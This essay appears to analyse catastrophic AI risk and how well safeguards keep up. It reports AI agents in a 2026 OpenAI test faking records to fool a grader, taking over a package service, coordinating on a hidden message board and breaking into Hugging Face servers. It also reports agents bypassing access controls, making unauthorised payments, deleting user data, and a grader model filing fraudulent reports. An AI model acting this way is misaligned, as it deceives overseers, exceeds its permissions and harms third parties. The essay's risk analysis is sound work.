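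OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, with alignment, containment, filters and monitoring each meant to catch what the others miss. This works well if the layers fail independently. But a model that is good at hacking might both break out of containment and interfere with the monitoring, so those two layers could fail together. OpenAI has its strongest models continually attack the containment, which should find some of these shared weaknesses. It has not published an estimate of how likely all four layers are to fail together.

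### Safety cases

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The operator has to explain why its plant is safe rather than follow a checklist, and critics can challenge each step.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering without enough of the method. AI safety cases usually focus on the moment of release and argue that the developer has found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. A company that writes its safety case only at the end of development may produce what safety engineers call "paper safety",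 a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 partly answer this criticism because they apply to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a head of research then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

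The dissenting report is a good precaution against safety that exists only on paper. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and there is no numerical limit on risk, so they have to decide for themselves what is safe enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

Some outside scrutiny began in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules for these assessments cover on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. None of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI audit included a promise not to interfere with publication, so it will matter how these rules work when an assessor finds something embarrassing.

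### Are safeguards getting stronger?

The clearest measurement of safeguards over time concerns misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute tries to find universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer almost any dangerous request. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still broke through the safeguards of every system they tested.

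The effort needed to break a model's safeguards rose 40-fold in six months, to seven hours of expert work, while time horizons grew only two- to threefold. This is evidence against the claim that all safeguards are falling behind, but the two rates are not directly comparable, since 40 times as much effort need not mean 40 times less misuse. Attackers can also use AI. Seven hours is within the 12-hour time horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, so a model without safeguards might eventually do much of the work of breaking another model's safeguards. A safeguard that takes a given number of human hours to break therefore offers less protection as capabilities grow.

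No comparable series exists for loss of control. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and by November it was monitoring all research and internal use of its frontier models. But outsiders cannot infer from this wider coverage what share of dangerous behaviour the monitors catch, or whether that share falls as models become more capable.

### How much effort goes into safety

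A company that steadily increased its effort on safety might keep up even if its present safeguards were weak, but AI companies rarely publish figures that would show whether their effort is increasing. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. The team broke up less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received close to that amount. In Gan's model of a single developer, 5 percent of compute goes to safety research, but this figure is an assumption.

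OpenAI has published one current figure, an August estimate that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the monitored models do. The figure covers running a safeguard, not developing better ones, and it is not a share of OpenAI's total compute. It suggests that the company will devote considerable compute to monitoring its models.

Even a reliable figure for safety research's share of compute would have to be compared with what the research achieves. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a constant 5 percent share gives safety researchers four times as much compute after a year. Whether that is enough depends on how much harder the newer models are to make safe.

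### A widening gap or only a large one?

The audits are much stronger evidence that safeguards are inadequate than that they are falling further behind. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered all public documents, while the later one covered only frameworks, so comparing them does not reveal a trend. The index's grades do not account for how much protection each company's models need. Weaker commitments give outsiders less to rely on, but OpenAI's pauses show that a company may become more cautious in practice while promising less.

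The order of events in particular cases is better evidence. In 2025, several companies added safeguards against biological misuse before they had established that their models were dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI had a model that might be Critical before it had worked out how to contain such a model. These cases concern different problems, so the change in order doesn't necessarily show a deterioration. A company can filter requests for help with a weapon without solving the harder problem of containing a model that is good at breaking out. The evidence is consistent with protection against misuse having improved considerably while protection against loss of control has lagged. The 6 percent median in the SaferAI audit also supports this view.

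The gap may also open and close with each generation of models instead of widening steadily. OpenAI rebuilt much of its containment within about three months of concluding that Astra might be Critical. Establishing a widening trend would require comparing several such episodes and finding that the shortfalls were getting larger or lasting longer. But the episodes may overlap, since Astra already had a more capable successor when OpenAI described its new safeguards in November.

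## How the gap could lead to a catastrophe

A missing safeguard causes harm only when something happens that it would have prevented, and that harm must grow a great deal before it counts as a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the path to catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as only a potential source of harm because the same model could do useful medical research.

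Chin complains that most writing about AI catastrophes leaves out the intermediate steps. These steps matter because a route to catastrophe can't be more likely than its least likely step. Someone who doubts a route can therefore look for its weakest step.

### Misuse

In the biological version, a person wants to kill a great many people but lacks the skill. This person needs access to a capable model and a way past its safeguards, and the attack has to be one that would fail without the model's help. The person then has to produce and release a pathogen that spreads faster than doctors and health authorities can contain it. Filters and checks on users can stop the attempt early, and disease surveillance and vaccines can still contain the outbreak after a release.

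There is good evidence for the early steps. Several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and the UK's AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. There is less evidence about how much difference that help would make. Chin wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting unknown ways to develop these weapons, so the concern is mainly that more people could follow the known ones. Amodei believes that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity.

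The physical work is probably the step most likely to fail. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with biological agents failed. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A good AI model might have spotted some of the cult's mistakes, but written advice can't fully replace laboratory experience, and how much of that experience AI can replace is uncertain.

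Even modest help from AI could matter if enough people tried to cause a catastrophe. In an invented example, if 1,000 people each made an attempt with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 1 percent. If AI raised each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the total would rise to about 63 percent, even though each attempt would still almost certainly fail. This is why so much of the worry is about novices, who far outnumber experts.

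The evidence on the early steps is even stronger for hacking. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Google and Anthropic have described criminals and state-backed hackers automating attacks with groups of AI agents. Researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to a victim's contacts without anyone clicking anything.

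An attacker who wants to cause mass deaths would find it hard to keep essential services down. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Most organisations recovered within days. The comparison is imperfect because a deliberate attacker would try to obstruct repairs, but the episode suggests that disabling millions of computers is much easier than keeping them disabled.

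Open-weight models weaken the safeguards at the start of both chains. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of these things once people have downloaded its model. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen malicious users switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Defenders benefit from open models too. According to Platformer, Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to defend itself in July 2026 because it could not use those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

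### Loss of control

In the second route nobody intends any harm. It needs six things to happen:

1. An agent pursues a goal that its developer did not intend.
2. Training and testing fail to correct this.
3. The agent gets around the limits on what it can reach.
4. People do not notice, or notice and do not stop it.
5. The agent can carry on after people try to stop it.
6. It does harm on a mass scale, or people never regain control.

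Different risk management is missing at each point. Better grading in training could prevent unintended goals, and better tests could reveal them. Containment limits what an agent can reach, and monitoring helps people stop it. If these fail, people need both a shutdown method the agent can't defeat and a way to recover. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is the best-documented case of the first four steps.

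### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

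The trouble had begun in training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were also using it to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around that time.

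OpenAI missed a clearer warning in June. According to its technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to discover that agents were using the package service as a message board during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company blocked the methods it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

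The next day, agents stuck on their tasks built a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task.

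The agents kept working after they obtained the flag because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the automatic grader to check how they had obtained it. They spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, including faking the records of their own actions. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

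On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally made public. A day later, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 servers, obtained passwords and keys for other internal systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents. The agents had reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had released. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

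Hugging Face stopped the attack and made it public on 16 July. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI began investigating its agents only on 19 July, when they set off an alarm by attacking its internal systems. It linked them to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

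OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. Agents increasingly probed for hidden files and grading code during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and the training rewarded some of this. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), explains that when a grading program doesn't detect a cheat, it still rewards it, which makes the cheat more likely next time.

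Oversight failed because OpenAI was not running its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and in June they had let the test continue.

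The agents did not show that they could survive a determined attempt to stop them. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded after many of their runs ended on 12 July. To escape permanently, an agent would need a copy of its model and somewhere to run it outside the developer's control. The agents came closest to persisting on 19 July, when some using a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI shut them out within about a day.

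METR's investigation was thorough for its length, but its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI to analyse most of the 1,300 very long transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second question is the most important one for judging the risk of a catastrophe.

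Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to describing the models as having gone rogue. She argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous models lets the company avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful they are. The missing monitors and the decision in June support her criticism. If she is right, the remedy is also clearer, because companies already know how to isolate a computer. But her criticism does not count against the route itself, because the third and fourth steps require a company with poor containment.

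### Amodei's forecast of a larger attack

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the ones in July, could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices that obey an attacker). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

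| Step in the forecast | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack targets nobody assigned | Observed | About 700 agents in July |
| Large groups work together | Observed | About 1,200 agents shared a message board |
| Agents break into outside companies | Observed on a small scale | 41 servers at Hugging Face |
| Capabilities grow enough within a year | Extrapolated | Recent progress |
| A developer runs equally misaligned agents with weak safeguards | Assumed | It happened once |
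| The attack spreads across the internet and resists removal | Assumed | No comparable case |

If time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, they will grow by a factor of 2.4 to 5.9 in the period Amodei gives. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because he does not say what the agents would need to be able to do. The assumption about safeguards is plausible but less certain than it was in July. OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. It has also extended its monitoring. But one careless test at any of several companies would make the assumption true.

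The last step has the least support. Hijacking devices in large numbers is an old problem and doesn't require AI. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article on the forecast, reports that the Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day a decade ago and later exceeded 600,000. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada took action against four botnets with over three million devices in total. Most of the devices were cameras, video recorders and routers, and three million is a tiny fraction of the billions of devices online.

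Security experts disagreed about the forecast when Sabin asked them. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought groups of agents could already do many billions of dollars in damage by compromising just a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, while AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. A company can cut off agents that use its model, and agents that use an open model still need someone to pay for their computing power, or have to steal it.

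A forecast of severe damage through a few software providers therefore has considerably better support than a forecast about the entire internet. Even the larger attack would not necessarily be a catastrophe in the sense of a million deaths. It might count as a lasting loss of control if nobody could ever remove the agents, but that is the part without precedent. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is still untested.

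### Other incidents in 2026

The July attack was unusually large, but it was not the only failure. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents doing things its staff had not authorised. Forlini reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they should act this way, then went ahead.

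In a case from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The incident was small, but it raises a concern about the second step of the loss-of-control route, because developers increasingly depend on AI to check AI.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another episode, in which outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German website for software developers that had received some 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records a case in July in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, deleted users' files and entire business databases without their consent.

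A company that searches harder for incidents and publishes more of them will have a longer list, so OpenAI's long list does not prove that its agents behave worse than other companies'. The Decoder notes that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it relies mostly on public reports and cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies never noticed or did not disclose.

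### Interaction among many agents

Groups of agents can fail in ways that no single agent would. In the third route, developers test their agents one at a time and find each acceptable. Once deployed, the agents interact, copy or provoke one another, and do damage faster than people can respond. The damage spreads because many institutions depend on the same systems. No one has tested the agents as a group, and no one has both the authority and the technical means to halt agents that belong to different owners.

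Chin connects this to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster even if every part works as designed. Automatic trading provided an example on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause on a Chicago futures exchange helped end the fall, but AI agents that act across the internet have no equivalent pause.

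The July incident is direct evidence that a group of agents can do more than any of its members could alone. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Others recruited agents with little budget left and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

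Agents also weakened one another's restraint. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. METR found 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them soon took part.

Agents also opposed one another. Some refused to join, some argued against particular tactics, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One group kept blocking another's work and ignored its requests to pause. A larger group is therefore not always more dangerous.

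This route has the least evidence for the step where a local failure becomes a global one. Nearly all the agents in July came from a single model, and Greenblatt estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for about 5 percent of the activity. All the agents belonged to one company, which could shut them down. Agents from rival companies would differ more, which might make it harder for them to cooperate, but nobody could stop them all at once.

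### Competition

Competition makes all three routes more likely if it shortens testing. If testers found half of the remaining serious flaws every four weeks, one in eight would be left after 12 weeks. Releasing the model after four weeks would leave half of them, four times as many. These figures are invented, and the flaws that testers find last may be the most dangerous.

There is also a standard economic reason to expect too little testing. Chin notes that some AI risks fall on people who had no part in the activity that caused them. In July, Hugging Face had to defend itself against OpenAI's test, in which it had no say. A company that doesn't bear the full cost of its accidents tends to spend too little on preventing them, and a close race with rivals makes each week of testing more expensive.

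The July incident is weak evidence that competition amplifies the risk, however. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over its package service. That looks hasty in hindsight, but pressure from rivals may not have been the reason. Amodei, who warns of a commercial "race to the bottom", also thinks companies can compete on safety. OpenAI's later pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay.

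Competition can also make it harder for companies to learn from each other's mistakes, since a company that reports an incident gives its rivals an advantage. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it kept this in mind while negotiating its text with OpenAI because it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed what had caused them. This approach works when small accidents come before large ones, people notice them, and there is time to make changes before the next one. OpenAI learned a good deal from the July attack, which it calls a "warning shot", but warnings in May and June had not prevented it. Most of OpenAI's other cases took months to surface. If models' time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by more than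 half in three months, so the lessons from a case may concern models that are already out of date.

Laws do little to speed this up. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events like the one on the German website. OpenAI reports its incidents under a framework it wrote itself.

Learning from accidents fails completely if the first serious one is irreversible. Engineers can clean hijacked computers and restore databases from copies, so even a very expensive cyberattack is usually recoverable. But nobody can recall a pathogen after its release or a model's weights after people have downloaded them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented disaster need not be permanent for humanity as a whole, because people live in many places and circumstances and some could adapt.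 Civilisation might therefore recover from a collapse, although the deaths would be irreversible.

They also describe a permanent loss of control without an accident, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer realistically take those decisions back. Since nothing dramatic happens, there may be no warning to learn from. The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the loss would be permanent, because people who delegate decisions can still change course if they keep the right to decide and a way to replace the systems.

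### From small incidents to mass deaths

Critics object that none of these incidents comes anywhere near killing a million people. Greg Notch of the security company Expel told Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how one thing leads to another. The goal of the agents in July was also harmless: they were trying to get a good test score, and mass murder would not have helped.

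The usual reply is that the incidents reveal a fault that could do more harm in a more capable system. A car whose brakes fail at walking pace may only dent a gate, but the same fault could kill someone on a motorway. Amodei uses this reasoning when he warns against dismissing the July incident just because it hurt no one.

This reply works well for only some steps. A more capable agent would be better at breaking into computers, working with others and avoiding detection, so small failures of this kind are evidence about larger ones. But it might still lack laboratories, money or computers of its own, and defenders would also have better tools. Greater capability also does not by itself give an agent a reason to do something that kills people.

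An agent can do great harm while pursuing a harmless goal, which partly answers the point about motives. Access, resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. In July, OpenAI found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access for the group, a small example of the tendency to seek these things. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist being stopped. An agent that kept running outside its developer's control after a serious attempt to shut it down would be much stronger evidence for the loss-of-control route than another break-in.

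## Whether risk management can catch up in time

The last of the four premises is that risk management will not catch up in time unless something changes. To refute it, a critic has to show that institutions on their present course will probably catch up before AI systems can do irreversible harm; showing that they could is not enough.

### Slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument that institutions have time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of better AI methods from the later stages of product development and adoption by people and organisations. They expect these later stages, where most benefits and risks arise, to take decades. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central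 power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work before they gained much from it.

Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could only expose them to real traffic gradually if they were to keep people safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution in other high-stakes uses, with organisations trusting an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable at minor ones. A robot that stole paperclips because it had been told to fetch them as quickly as possible would never be trusted with important decisions. If this is right, regulators would have years to respond even to a sudden jump in capabilities.

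Economic data do not show whether AI adoption will stay slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that people have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electricity, but that its effect on the whole economy is not yet visible. This is consistent with AI changing the economy slowly, but also with a rapid change that is still in its early years. Some forecasters expect very capable systems to remove the obstacles to their own adoption, for instance by learning on the job.

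Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, however. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how well society prepares.

The July 2026 incident is also a problem for the original argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted the main model involved and before anyone had trusted the agents with important decisions. Ordinary security would have made the break-in much harder, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, because the agents used login credentials that people had carelessly left in public. That is a reason to improve security, but it doesn't show that the improvement will come in time.

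Narayanan (2026) also said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, that the theory holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that build better AI systems with little human help. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes such a discontinuity easier to imagine, but is not one itself.

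### What older industries did

Steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and early airlines all competed at the expense of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this kind of competition is common and that governments know how to end it, by making companies pay for the harm they cause or by inspecting their work. The market sometimes rewards caution too. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. If AI follows the same pattern, today's weak safeguards are to be expected in a young industry.

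Risk management has sometimes taken decades to catch up with a new technology. American steamboats entered commercial service in 1807, and boiler explosions soon followed. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and an effective one, with federal inspectors, only in 1852. But after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress acted within a year to require evidence that new drugs were safe. Governments can evidently act quickly, but in both cases Congress acted after people had died.

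Boilers also changed slowly enough that the lessons of one explosion still applied to the next generation of boats. With AI, institutions could keep improving and still fall further behind, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the counterexample of social media, which governments have been slow to regulate, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm. After a plane crash, by contrast, investigators usually know which aircraft to examine. Some AI harms will be similarly easy to trace, but others will not. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police without knowing that another company's test had caused it, which suggests that harm by AI agents may be hard to trace even when the damage is obvious.

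*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) sensibly proposes that governments handle most uses of AI, such as coding assistants and customer service, with the standards, audits and liability rules they already have. For extreme uses, it calls for stronger precautions, including release in stages and a reliable way to switch systems off. The record of older industries is good evidence about the ordinary uses, but the fourth premise mostly concerns the extreme ones.

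### AI as a tool for defence and safety research

If AI speeds up defence and safety research as much as it speeds up attacks and capabilities research, the gap need not widen. Computer security offers some encouragement. For years, programmers have had free tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. They find flaws on a scale no human can match. Attackers can use them too, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more because they know their own systems better and can test them first.

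But defenders must also repair the flaws they find. Suppose a hospital needs 10 days to find a flaw in its software and 50 days to test and install the repair, while an attacker needs 30 days to find the same flaw and write an attack. If both start on the same day, the hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI then makes finding flaws and writing attacks ten times as fast, the attacker is ready after 3 days and the hospital after 51, so the exposure grows to 48 days. AI can also help install repairs, but a hospital can't restart its equipment whenever it likes.

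Companies that sell AI have given a similar warning. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others wrote that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the signatories also thought AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Some signatories sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in raising the alarm. But Kapoor and Narayanan, who have no such interest, agree that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk and that the transition will not be smooth by default.

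AI work on alignment is harder to check than AI work on finding software flaws. Anyone can run an attack to see whether a flaw is real, but people have to judge an AI system's argument that its successor will be safe, perhaps with help from another AI system that they also have reason to doubt. The OpenAI model that tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation in October was itself grading other models. AI companies plan to use AI for much of their safety research, so how well people can check the results may matter more than how quickly the systems produce them.

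### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The best recent example of defenders getting ahead is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and were withholding their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

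On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. An earlier plan had already set a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the advice the same day (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*). The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, told organisations to act urgently within its existing timetable. Australian officials also joined the call (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

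Several things made this case unusually favourable. The developers were looking for such weaknesses and found them before releasing the models. They had also practised on attacks that affected no system in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

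More importantly, a replacement already existed. In 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, started looking for cryptographic methods that could withstand quantum computers, and it published its first finished standards in 2024. These post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", meaning code-breaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). A few large companies can also spread the repair widely, since they control the most popular browsers, phones and cloud services.

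Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, plan to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027, though that is several years sooner than they originally planned. If open-weight models trail the best public ones by the 6 to 10 months that the AI Security Institute measured in 2025, they will match today's public models between June and October 2027. The models that found the weaknesses are presumably stronger than today's public models, so open-weight models will take longer to match them. The two companies should therefore finish before criminals can download a model that repeats the discovery, but many organisations with old equipment probably won't.

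It is already too late to protect some data, because new cryptography cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to read it later. The secrecy about which algorithms are weak also leaves organisations unable to decide which systems to repair first. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume the worst about both main families of older public-key methods.

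The favourable conditions are mostly missing elsewhere. If an AI developer discovered tomorrow that it could not control its best model, it would have no finished standard for a controllable replacement. A misaligned agent, unlike a weakness in cryptography, may also act while people are trying to fix it. The cryptography case is good evidence that early testing and years of preparation help, but that preparation began ten years ago in response to another threat.

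### What caution costs

Other critics accept that risk management may not catch up by itself but think forcing it to would do more harm than good. Kapoor and Narayanan compare strict limits on AI with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which have required a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those efforts could work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. But the main techniques for building AI are public, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would therefore have to tighten its rules repeatedly, for example by banning open-weight models or requiring a licence for each release.

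Such rules would concentrate power in a few licensed companies and the officials who supervise them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people and governments using AI for their own ends are more dangerous than AI that escapes control, so they regard concentrated power as a cause of catastrophe as well as a drawback. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, they would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

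Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. They oppose restricting developers partly because the burden falls on companies that are not directly responsible for the harm. That is true of a company whose customer plans an attack, but not of a company whose own agents break into someone else's computers. Resilience also has to be built, and they complain that the US government has done little to build it, even where both sides of the AI debate agree on what to do. Their proposal therefore requires a change, which the fourth premise allows for.

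Delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so delaying a complete cure by a year would lead to about that many deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed a million people by 60 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion, a reduction of less than a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough. This comparison leaves out every other benefit and harm, but it shows why people who fear a terrible pandemic may be less willing to accept a delay than people who fear extinction.

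If a safety-minded company or country slows down alone, a reckless rival may take the lead, and the most dangerous systems may end up with the weakest safeguards. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the cautious party is and how long it wants to wait.

### Amodei's case for pacing

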